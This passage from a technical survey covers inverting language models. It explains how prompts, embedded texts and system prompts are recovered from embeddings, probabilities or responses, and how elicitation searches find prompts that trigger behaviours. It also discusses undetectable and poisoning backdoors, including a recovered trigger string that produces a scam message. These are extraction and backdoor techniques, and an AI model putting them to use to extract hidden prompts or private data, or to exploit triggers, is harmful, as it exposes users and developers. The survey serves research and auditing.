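A class can be defined as all inputs whose activations lie within a tolerance ε of a given activation (an ε-preimage). But distance between activations is an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the final layer of Mistral-7B, two of the near-identical code snippets were about 1.1 apart, while no two of the fox prompts were closer than 3.5. With a tolerance of 2, those two snippets would count as equivalent but no two fox prompts would, even though every fox prompt leads to "dog". Defining the class by the output avoids this problem, but it can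 group prompts that work in unrelated ways, such as the famous sentence and the "Repeat after me" instruction.

### When finding an input is infeasible

Defining a class of inputs by their output also doesn't provide a way to find them. SipIt is fast because it can check one token at a time against an activation. Someone searching for an input that triggers a hidden behaviour has no such activation, and the search can be infeasible even when many inputs would work.

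In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, so that anyone with a secret key can get any application approved by altering a few details. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be built so that, without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even given a complete description of the altered classifier. Seeing doctored applications does not help anyone without the key produce a new one.

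"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on this assumption.

The result is about classifiers that someone has deliberately sabotaged. It does not imply that the accidental faults of an ordinary chatbot are equally hard to trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from people who inspect the classifier's internals. An expert might therefore use mechanistic interpretability to discover that a backdoor exists, even though inversion could not find an input that activates it.

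Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor, for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, that no efficient method can detect even by inspecting the weights and the training data. Their proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, are hard to solve. This backdoor is easier to copy, however, because anyone who sees one doctored input can make more.

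Attackers who can only tamper with training data have less power. They add examples that pair a trigger with the response they want, and the model learns a rule for recognising triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if this kind of training can teach the model the rule, a defender can learn it in the same way from equally many labelled examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and defeated the defender. But the defender's examples must include known triggers, so the proof does not help an auditor who has not found one yet.

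## Reconstruction experiments: recovering the original text

In theory, a model's exact next-token probabilities almost always identify the prompt, but someone still has to work out what it was. Since 2023, several groups have tested how often they can recover the text. They run a model on a text, hide the text, and try to reconstruct it from an embedding, next-token probabilities or the response alone. A correct reconstruction shows that the output, together with the method's prior information about language, provided enough information to identify the text. A failure is harder to interpret because the information may be missing or the method may have been too weak to use it.

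### Guess, embed, correct

Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, is a method for turning embeddings back into text. It uses two trained language models, an inverter that writes a first guess and a corrector that improves it. Many organisations store embeddings of their documents so that they can search them by meaning, and Vec2Text challenged the assumption they often make that nobody can recover the text.

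Suppose the hidden text is "The patient stopped taking warfarin in May". The inverter receives only the text's embedding and guesses "The patient started taking warfarin in March". Vec2Text embeds this guess with the same model that produced the target embedding, and the two embeddings differ somewhat. The corrector then receives both embeddings, the difference between them, and the words of the guess. It has learned from millions of training examples which changes in wording go with which differences between embeddings. It might now write "The patient stopped taking warfarin in March". Vec2Text embeds the new guess and repeats the process, up to 50 times in the main experiments. It can also use beam search, which keeps several guesses at each round instead of one.

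In their strongest result, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, a freely available model. Seputis and Langerak repeated the experiment on 1,000 texts in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and recovered 94%.

| Rounds of correction | Exact recovery, original | Exact recovery, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first guess only) | 0% | 0% |
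| 1 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50, with beam search | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The repetition used the original study's trained models, so it confirms the measurements but doesn't show that a newly trained inverter would do as well. The embeddings were the same in the last two rows, so the jump from 41% to 92% came entirely from a better search. Someone who stopped at 41% might have wrongly concluded that most of the embeddings lacked the information needed to recover the original text.

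Recovery was much worse for longer texts. For passages of about 81 tokens, embedded with an older OpenAI model, Seputis and Langerak recovered 8.1% exactly, close to the original study's 8.0%. But the same inverter, which Morris and colleagues had trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, did even worse on 32-token texts, recovering only 4.8%. The original study had recovered 60.9% of these shorter texts using a separate inverter for that length, which is not public. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on whether the inverter's training texts resembled the hidden text.

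An inverter can also fill gaps with plausible language. After "The patient stopped taking", a medicine is a good guess whatever the embedding contains. Passwords are harder to guess this way, so Seputis and Langerak tested inverters on 3,000 passwords from a real leak. The 128-token inverter, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "sandy13"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base inverter recovered none, possibly because it had less training data. These results show that at least some embeddings preserve spelling as well as meaning.

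### Newer embeddings and the help of ordinary phrasing

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base. Their test texts were 60 to 80 characters long, with 800 in each category. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original text, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Texts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
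|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The original study recovered 92% of 32-token texts from GTR-base embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes recovered at most 14.8% from the same model's embeddings, but they allowed only five rounds of correction, did not use beam search, and used different texts. Both figures depend on the recovery method and the texts as well as the embedding model.

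Many health questions follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...", so an inverter that can recover the topic from the embedding can often supply the usual phrasing. The high rate for these questions therefore does not show that embeddings store medical information especially well. Measuring how much the reconstructions depend on the embeddings would have required testing the inverter with shuffled or missing embeddings, which Elaasar and Lopes did not do. They say that their results therefore cannot separate what the embedding contributes from what the inverter has already learned about language.

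### Embeddings protected by noise

Morris and colleagues also suggested adding a little random noise to every number in the embedding as a defence. The right amount of noise makes Vec2Text mostly fail while document search still works. Seputis and Langerak found the same.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why Vec2Text is easy to disrupt in this way. The corrector relies on the difference between the target embedding and the embedding of the current guess. If the attacker can only use the noisy version of the embedding model, both embeddings contain noise, and the noise in their difference has twice the variance. With 768 numbers per embedding and a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.28 in a single embedding and about 0.39 in the difference. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the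 corrector eventually responds mostly to noise.

Their remedy is to train a network to remove the noise before inversion. Normally this requires pairs of noisy and clean embeddings, and the attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues use a statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If y is a noisy embedding with d numbers and h(y) is the network's cleaned version, they minimise

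‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The first term measures how far the network moves the embedding. In the second, div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input, as it would if the network passed the noise straight through. On average, the expression equals the squared distance between h(y) and the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding does not appear in it. For example, a network that changes nothing has a first term of zero and a divergence of d, which leaves dσ², the average squared length of the noise.

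Wang and colleagues compare the results using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share (scaled here from 0 to 100). On GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens, standard Vec2Text scored 63 without noise and 13 with it. Training it on noisy embeddings raised the score with noise to 19, and adding the noise-removing network raised it to 49, so most of the information that the noise seemed to have destroyed was still in the embeddings.

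Wang and colleagues also tested ZSInvert, a method that searches for a text whose embedding is close to the target instead of training an inverter. On a second embedding model, GTE-base, the embeddings of the texts it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to those of the originals, where 1 means the same direction. But the texts' BLEU score was only 1. Wang and colleagues' own method had a lower similarity, 0.86, but a much higher BLEU score, 32. So even a small ε-preimage of an embedding can contain texts that share almost no wording with the original.

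For longer documents, researchers often settle for recovering the meaning. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to reconstruct clinical trial abstracts, which averaged 304 tokens, from their embeddings. The embeddings of the reconstructed abstracts had an average similarity of 0.87 to the original embeddings. Vec2Text reached 0.77 after further training on the same kind of abstract, or 0.82 when it received a separate embedding for each section. These scores suggest that the reconstructed abstracts describe similar trials, but they don't show that the number of patients or the size of the effect is right, and an investigator would probably need those details.

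### Reading the prompt from next-token probabilities

It is more surprising that a chatbot's next-token probabilities reveal the prompt than that an embedding reveals its text, because the probabilities are only meant to help choose the next word, while an embedding is meant to summarise the whole text. The inverter in *Language Model Inversion* uses only the probabilities for the first token of the response. For Llama-2 7B, these are a list of 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The method takes their logarithms, cuts the list into 42 pieces and converts each piece into a vector that a small language model takes as input in place of a word. The small model then writes the prompt. It learned to do this from about 2.3 million prompts and the probabilities that Llama-2 computed for them.

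The inverter exactly recovered 27% of the prompts it had not seen. The figure was 23% for the chat version of Llama-2, and it fell to 8% and 7% on two collections unlike the training data. Many of the other reconstructions kept the structure of the prompt but changed its content. For example, a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* became a similar question about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct publication year for Salinger's book.

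Nazir and Morris improved on this by using the probabilities for many tokens of the response. Full lists of probabilities would take up too much space, but they are highly redundant. A language model computes all its logits from one final activation vector h, by multiplying h by a fixed vector wᵢ for each token i. It follows that

log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

where p_V is the probability of some reference token. Each such difference is a weighted sum of the entries of h. If h has 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, then 4,096 suitably chosen differences carry all the information in about 128,000 probabilities. In effect, anyone who can see enough of the probabilities also has the model's final activation, up to a fixed linear transformation.

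The compressed lists for 32 or 64 tokens fit into the inverter. On the same kind of prompts as before, exact recovery from Llama-2 Chat rose from 23% to 51%. On a collection of programming requests it reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only the text of the response. Most of the gain on the programming requests came from using more of the response. An inverter trained on 16 tokens recovered 23% of the requests from the first 16 tokens and 57% from the first 32.

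Nazir and Morris attribute this mainly to repetition. Chatbots tend to restate the request, so a detail from the end of the prompt may appear only later in the response. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" from the prompt when the response reached the word "fear". But it recovered "felt" after the response reached "have", so not every clue is a repeated word.

The inverter recovered only 13% of questions exactly from a collection about helpfulness and harmlessness. On system prompts, the developer's hidden instructions, it had BLEU scores of 8 and 11 on two collections, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts. It also had to be trained for one particular model. When a version of it was used on the larger Llama-2 13B without retraining, its score for recovering individual words fell by almost half.

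### Recovering the prompt from the response alone

Outsiders usually see only the text of a response. Output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced in 2024, trains an inverter on pairs of responses and prompts. If several responses to the same hidden instructions are available, it can use all of them. The 17% figure for programming requests comes from this method.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, suspected that a separate inverter has to relearn much of what the target model has already learned. In their method, a small network converts the response into vectors, and the target model itself generates the prompt from them. The small network first learns to produce similar vectors for different responses to the same prompt, which reduces the effect of random word choice. It then learns to produce vectors from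 which the target model will generate the correct prompt.

Across eight collections of user prompts, this method recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly from a single response, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. Output2prompt had done much better in Nazir and Morris's tests, with 21% on their main collection, but they trained it on far more prompts and always used the target model's most likely token at each step. Ye and colleagues sampled responses at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Recovery rates can therefore differ between studies for reasons unrelated to the inversion method.

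In one test, Ye and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2, instead of the target model to write the prompt. Exact recovery hardly changed, going from 6.65% to 6.55% in that experiment, and BLEU fell from 35 to 33. The method therefore seems to depend mostly on having a good general-purpose language model. This weakens their interpretation that the results support the idea of a reverse mapping from responses to prompts already contained in a language model.

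For system prompts, the method recovered the exact wording only 0.4% of the time, even with eight responses to each prompt. But GPT-4o, used in place of a human judge, gave the reconstructions a score of 94.2. Such reconstructions may be good enough for someone who wants to copy a product, but they would be much less useful to an investigator who needs to know whether the instructions contained the word "never".

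No method can recover a prompt if the response does not distinguish it from other prompts. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2".

### Searching for the exact prompt

Trained inverters produce a likely prompt, which may be wrong without anyone noticing. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces SODA, an algorithm that searches for a prompt and checks whether it reproduces the recorded output. SODA needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but the only record it needs from the original run is the output, whereas SipIt needs the activation at every position.

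The search minimises a penalty that should be zero for the correct prompt. When the investigator has the logits, the penalty is the distance between the recorded next-token probabilities and those the model computes for the candidate prompt, summed over the recorded tokens. In theory, only the correct prompt makes this sum zero.

When only the text is available, SODA assumes that the model always picked its most likely token. The penalty for each token of the response is the highest probability of any token in the vocabulary minus the probability of the token that appeared. Suppose the recorded response starts with "over", and with a candidate prompt the model gives "under" a probability of 0.6 and "over" 0.3. The penalty for that token is 0.3. The penalty is zero for any prompt that makes "over" the most likely token, whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.99, so many different prompts can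 have a total penalty of zero.

Gradient descent makes many small adjustments, but tokens can't be adjusted gradually because nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". SODA therefore replaces each token of the candidate prompt with a blend of the whole vocabulary, such as 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% everything else. The model receives the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their shares. All tokens start with equal shares. Each step adjusts the shares to reduce the penalty, then pulls them slightly back towards equality so that no token becomes fixed too early. After each step, SODA also makes a real prompt by taking the token with the largest share from each blend, and tests it. The search ends if that prompt's penalty is zero, apart from rounding errors.

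Searches of this kind often get stuck at a prompt that is better than its neighbours but still wrong. SODA therefore clears the optimiser's memory of recent gradients every 50 steps, which lets the search change direction suddenly, and restarts from random blends every 1,500 steps. The full algorithm exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens. This fell to 20.0% without the pull towards equality and to 44.2% without clearing the optimiser's memory.

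That 79.5% is for a tiny language model with 33 million parameters, which researchers had trained on children's stories, and SODA had the complete logits for one output token. The best competing method recovered 19.7%. The rate is also an average over ten prompt lengths, and it hides a steep decline:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
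| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |

Model size alone does not explain why some models were harder to invert than others. GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters. Skapars and colleagues think vocabulary size matters more, and Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as that of the other two models. Nobody has shown that SODA works on models as large as those behind current chatbots, or on prompts hundreds of tokens long.

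Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories like those the small model was trained on, and 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments. With 100 different starting points, it could recover some sentences of up to 17 tokens. Adding a term that favours fluent prompts, which acts as a prior, raised the rate for the stories only slightly, to 98.1%. Bayes' rule would predict this, because a prior has little effect when the output almost completely determines the prompt.

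### Why text is so much harder

SODA's exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 3.6% with 25 tokens of response text and no logits. A more detailed experiment suggests that text contains somewhat more information about the prompt than this drop implies.

Skapars and colleagues gave SODA 1,000 steps to recover random prompts of at most three tokens from responses of different lengths, and counted how often a match it reported was the wrong prompt. When the response was a single token, 98.2% of the reported matches were wrong. One token contains too little information to identify the prompt, since a great many prompts lead to any given word. With ten tokens, 48.8% of the reported matches were wrong, and with 50 tokens none were.

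But even with 50 tokens, SODA found only 16.5% of the prompts. Since it reported no wrong matches, the other searches must have ended without finding any prompt that reproduced the response. The text probably contained enough information to identify most of these very short prompts, and the search failed to use it. A penalty based only on the top choice gives the search little guidance, because a small improvement in the prompt often leaves the top choice unchanged.

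Logits guide the search much better, and a small fraction of them is enough. For the same short prompts, the 100 highest logits for a single output token, just 0.2% of the vocabulary, were enough to recover 91.8%. The trained inverter in *Language Model Inversion* did poorly until it had almost the entire list, but its prompts were much longer, so it may have needed the extra detail.

### Planted triggers, private data and false accusations

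Skapars and colleagues tried SODA on three practical problems. One was to recover backdoor triggers from Pythia-1.4B, a model that competition organisers had sabotaged. One trigger was "rep ranked fine loves focuses", which made the model produce an instruction to tell every contact that "you're in danger and need money". SODA found six triggers in under 1,000 steps each. These were the exact strings from the training data, not other strings with the same effect.

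However, SODA used the logits that the model computed after each trigger. Someone investigating an attack might have these logits if the system logged them, but an auditor who only suspects a backdoor does not. The experiment also reports six successes without giving a success rate.

In another test, SODA was used to recover synthetic personal data from inputs of 15 to 24 tokens. It did not recover any input completely. It correctly recovered 139 tokens of personal data, including 9 from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers, but this was less than 1% of the total. That is close to useless to an investigator reconstructing one particular conversation, though it might be of some use to a thief with a very large collection of outputs.

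The third problem is slander, which is Skapars and colleagues' term for falsely claiming that a company's model wrote something harmful. If SODA finds a prompt that exactly reproduces the recorded logits, the claim is very likely true. In their tests with full logits, SODA never reported a wrong prompt, even when it searched for prompts of the wrong length.

A failed search is much weaker evidence. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, and Skapars and colleagues argue that after a failed search one can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produced the output. But 90% is the chance of finding such a prompt if there is one, and confidence that there isn't one also depends on how likely it was before the search. If the investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that a four-token prompt produced the output, a failed search lowers that to about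 9%, but if they started at 90%, it is still 47%. The search also has to be repeated for every possible prompt length, and it rarely succeeds even at lengths well short of a typical chatbot conversation.

The accuser will usually have only a screenshot, with no logits. The company needs to know whether its model wrote the text in response to an innocent question. Without logits, finding a prompt that reproduces the text proves very little about this, because almost any model will produce almost any short text if the prompt is "Repeat after me" followed by that text.

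### Who could use inversion in an investigation

Inversion is most useful to investigators when they have stored embeddings of short texts. If a company has deleted its customers' messages but kept the embeddings, someone with access to the same embedding model may be able to restore many of the messages. They can check each candidate by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored embedding. ZSInvert's results show that a close match does not prove the candidate is correct, so the match needs to be very close.

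Next-token probabilities are harder to obtain. Some services show the probabilities of a few top tokens, and some let customers add a bonus to any token's score. A customer can then find the smallest bonus that makes a given token the model's top choice, and calculate the token's original probability from it. With Nazir and Morris's compression, the customer needs only a few thousand probabilities instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. But this only works while the customer can query the model with the hidden prompt in place, so it can reveal a running chatbot's hidden instructions but not what another customer typed last week.

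Developers have the weights that SODA requires, but they rarely have a reason to keep logits without keeping prompts. The compressed probabilities for Nazir and Morris's two million training responses took up more than 500 gigabytes, or about 250 kilobytes for 16 tokens of text, while the corresponding prompt would fit into a few hundred bytes. Deleting prompts would also fail to protect customers' privacy if the developer kept logits from which others could reconstruct those prompts.

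Journalists, regulators and users who have only a response can use inversion to infer what the prompt was probably about, but they will seldom establish its wording.

### Recovered words and words that mattered

Recovering a prompt from an output, like exactly inverting the activations, does not show which words in the prompt led to the response. An output can contain traces of a word that had practically no effect. *Language Model Inversion* replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives most weight to likely tokens, so it reflects changes that would affect the text. The other counted how many bits changed in the stored probabilities. Far from the replaced word, the divergence could drop to zero while many bits still differed. Those bits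 help an inverter tell the two passages apart, but they mostly concern words that the model would almost never write.

Embeddings provide similar evidence. Seputis and Langerak used only 8 bits to store each number in an embedding, which removes fine detail. On a collection of arguments called ArguAna, Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19, while the quality of document search stayed the same. Search quality hardly changed on four other collections, so document search had not relied on the detail that Vec2Text lost. Vec2Text had not learned to handle rounded embeddings, however, and given Wang and colleagues' success with noise, a better inverter might well recover more of the text.

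An inverter can also miss the part of the prompt that matters most. It recovered the structure of the question about Steinbeck, but not the author, the book or the prize. The probabilities for the first token of the response did not favour either book's title. Yet a good answer to the question about Steinbeck would be a poor answer to the one about Salinger, so the missing names must affect what the model should write later. Ranking the prompt's words by how easily the inverter recovered them would put "can it be concluded that" above "Steinbeck".

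## Search experiments: finding many prompts that produce one behaviour

Reconstruction has one right answer, the text the model received. The medical chatbot's developer has a different task if she already has the customer's message and wants to know what other prompts would lead to the same dangerous advice. She needs many prompts, none of which has to match the customer's, and would like to know which ones other customers are likely to type. Researchers call this kind of search elicitation. Its ideal result would be the posterior over inputs.

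### Auditing as optimisation

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats auditing as a search over pairs of prompts and outputs. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) that is high when prompt x and output o show the behaviour of interest, for example when x is French and o is English. The search algorithm, ARCA, looks for a high-scoring pair in which o is what the model writes after x when it always picks the most likely next token.

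A pair either meets that last condition or doesn't, which gives the search no hint about whether it is getting closer. ARCA therefore maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If the whole output has a probability above one half, so does each of its tokens, and each must then be the model's top choice.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. Running the model on every possible replacement would take too long, so ARCA ranks the whole vocabulary with a quick gradient-based estimate, runs the model on the top few candidates and keeps the best one. With GPT-2, it found French-looking prompts that the model continues in English. For example, GPT-2 continues "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor".

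In another test, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a particular US senator. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the better of two earlier methods. Some of the prompts were informative. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office, and "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, a senator from Texas. Other prompts, such as "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completed with Ed Markey, are harder to learn from.

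### Why the search returns nonsense

Many of ARCA's prompts were gibberish, and one reason may be that sensible prompts are vastly outnumbered. If 100 tokens could sensibly come next at every point in a prompt, there would be 10²⁰ sensible ten-token prompts. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of that length, or roughly 10²⁷ others for every sensible one. Even if a sensible prompt is far more likely to work than a random string, the best of the other strings may well work better than the best sensible prompt.

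*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) took 371 questions and answers and searched for prompts that would make a small Llama model give each answer. Searching on likelihood alone often found prompts that made the answer more probable than the original question did, but these prompts were unreadable, which the paper attributes to the missing prior.

Their results suggest that the prior is only part of the problem. They also ran a version of the search that included the prior. Starting from random tokens, it produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for the answer "Roger Federer". Its prompts were much more fluent when it started from a readable question. Swapping single tokens seldom turns noise into a sentence, because most of the intermediate steps are still noise.

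Jones and colleagues made ARCA's prompts more natural in two ways. They added the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens to the score, which works as a prior, and they fixed the opening words, for example as "She said". The prompts also became more natural when ARCA searched a larger model, even without these changes.

### Evil twins

A nonsense prompt can reproduce the effect of an ordinary one remarkably well. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, generated 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary prompts with the chat model Vicuna-7B. For each set of responses d₁ to d₁₀₀, they searched for the prompt x that maximises

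log p(d₁|x) + log p(d₂|x) + … + log p(d₁₀₀|x)

With enough responses, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the responses to the original prompt and the responses to x. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the responses and asked to guess the prompt.

| Prompt | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." (original) | 0 |
| "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" (GPT-4's guess) | 19.4 |
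| "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" (search) | 3.7 |

A divergence of 3.7 means a typical response to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable after the garbled prompt. After GPT-4's question, it is roughly 270 million times less probable. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself for 92 of the 100 prompts. Melamed and colleagues call the resulting prompts evil twins.

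This twin is partly intelligible, since it keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The number probably affects the form of every response, but GPT-4's fluent question left it out. To test whether only the recognisable tokens matter, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token. The replacements generally changed the model's responses more for the twins than for the original prompts, which suggests that even the odd-looking tokens matter.

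The twins also worked on models other than Vicuna, so their effect does not depend on the peculiarities of one network. GPT-4 judged the responses to 100 twins on each model and gave the highest of three ratings to 71 on Vicuna, 75 on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

An evil twin has some explanatory value because it refutes certain claims. If someone says that the model lists two methods because the request is a grammatical English sentence, the twin shows that neither grammar nor English is necessary. But it is a poor explanation of why a user got that list, because nobody would type it. Small changes to the twin also stop it from working, which disqualifies it as an explanation on Hitchcock and Woodward's account.

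The twin may not work the same way as the original. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier research that traced the activations of machine-generated prompts and comparable natural text through a model's layers, and found that they often followed distinct pathways. If the twin and the original also differ in this way, a preimage containing both groups together different mechanisms that produce the same output, which makes it a poor explanation of that output.

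Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term to the search to make the prompts more readable. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original prompt's behaviour better than twins found without the term in only 30% of comparisons.

### Predicting text backwards

Researchers can train a model to write the text that would come before a given output, instead of pushing a search towards readable text. A backward language model learns from reversed text to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given "over the lazy dog", it should assign a high probability to "jumps", then to "fox", and so on back to the start of the sentence.

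Reversing the order is mathematically legitimate, because the product of token probabilities can run in either direction:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ) × p(xₙ₋₁|xₙ) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ)

A perfect backward model would give the probability of each beginning given the ending, with the prior already included. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) compares pairs of models that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in direction. Retraining an existing model to predict backward is harder than training it further in its usual direction. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), a model already trained on ordinary text improved quickly on reversed text, but its errors stayed higher than on ordinary text.

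Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, trained a backward model to generate and score questions for a given response. Both groups mainly used these models to choose among a forward model's answers, on the principle that a good answer should make its question easy to guess. This improved Yin and colleagues' results on one mathematics competition by up to 15%.

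A backward model learns which texts come before others in its own training data, so it has no information about faults in a particular chatbot's training. If such a fault makes the medical chatbot recommend a wrong dose, the backward model can suggest plausible questions, but someone still has to run the chatbot on them to see which lead to the bad advice.

### A random walk through prompts

Nando Tezoh and colleagues combine a backward model with a forward model. The backward model, trained on questions and answers, writes a first question for a given answer. Their algorithm then proposes edits that replace one or two tokens, insert one or delete one. It uses the forward model to decide whether to accept each edit.

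This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too large to list. Ignoring a correction for edits that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other, the probability of moving from prompt x to prompt x′ is

min(1, p(x′)p(y|x′) / p(x)p(y|x))

The walk always accepts a more probable prompt, and accepts a prompt one tenth as probable as the current one one time in ten. The unknown denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out when the two probabilities are divided. If the walk runs long enough, the time it spends at each prompt is proportional to that prompt's posterior probability.

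For "Roger Federer", the original question was "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title". The walk ended at "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is awkward but understandable. A language model compared the walk's prompts with those from three searches that started from random tokens, and rated the walk's prompts the most plausible for 329 of the 371 questions.

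However, "long enough" can be very long. To get from "The quick brown fox jumps" to "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" by small edits, the walk has to pass through jumbled mixtures of the two. If the best route includes a mixture a billion times less probable than the starting prompt, the walk will accept that step about once in a billion tries. In practice, the walk will find only the kind of prompt it started near.

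Nando Tezoh and colleagues found that the walks accepted only about 2% of proposed edits, which they take as a sign that the walks started in high-probability regions. A walk stuck in one such region would also accept few edits. They also found that two ways of proposing edits reached similar average probabilities. Both started from questions written by the backward model, so the similarity does not show that either found every kind of question.

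### Training an investigator

A walk has to start again for every new output. Li and colleagues instead train an investigator, a language model that receives a target output and writes prompts meant to produce it. Once trained, the investigator can write prompts for new outputs without a new search.

Let q(x|y) be the probability that the investigator writes prompt x for output y. The training objective for a given output is

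L = E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log q(x|y)] − β₂ E[−log p(x)]

where E is the average over the prompts that the investigator writes. The first term rewards success, meaning prompts after which the target model is likely to produce y. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when it writes many different ones. The third penalises prompts that are improbable as text, so it favours fluency.

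If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the three terms combine into

L = E[log p(x)p(y|x) − log q(x|y)]

By Bayes' rule, p(x)p(y|x) equals p(y)p(x|y), so

L = log p(y) − D(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y))

The investigator can't change log p(y), which depends only on the target model. The divergence D is zero only if q is the posterior. Maximising L is therefore the same as approximating the posterior.

In their main experiment on ordinary text, Li and colleagues actually used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1. With these weights, the best possible investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

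[p(y|x) × p(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

For the three candidate prompts for "over the lazy dog", with the same invented priors and likelihoods as before, this gives quite different proportions:

| Prompt | Equal weights (posterior) | Weights of 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | 99.9% | 73% |
| "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" | 0.1% | 27% |
| Nonsense string | effectively 0 | 0.01% |

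The lower weight on the prior helps the investigator find unusual prompts, but the proportions no longer indicate how the output usually comes about. Nonsense strings could also become likely again if there were enough of them. A million such strings, instead of one, would together receive about 99% of the probability under the second set of weights, and still practically none under the first. Li and colleagues note that starting from a pretrained language model also keeps the investigator's prompts fluent, so training may not reach this mathematical optimum.

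### Three stages of training

Training begins with supervised learning. Li and colleagues took a million passages from the web, had Llama-3.1 8B continue each one, and trained the investigator to produce the passage from its continuation. These training pairs are easy to make because running a model forwards is much easier than inverting it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough investigator, this stage alone would teach the investigator the posterior over prompts given a continuation, with the web passages as the prior. In practice, it produced prompts on the right topic that often failed to elicit the exact target.

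In the next stage, direct preference optimisation, the investigator writes several prompts for a target output, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that give that output a higher probability under the target model. This worked, but some investigators learned to rely mostly on asking the model to repeat the target. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", such an investigator would write "repeat after me, most inexhaustible source of magic".

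That prompt is in the preimage, but the trick works for nearly any text, so the prompt gives no information about what led the model to produce this one.

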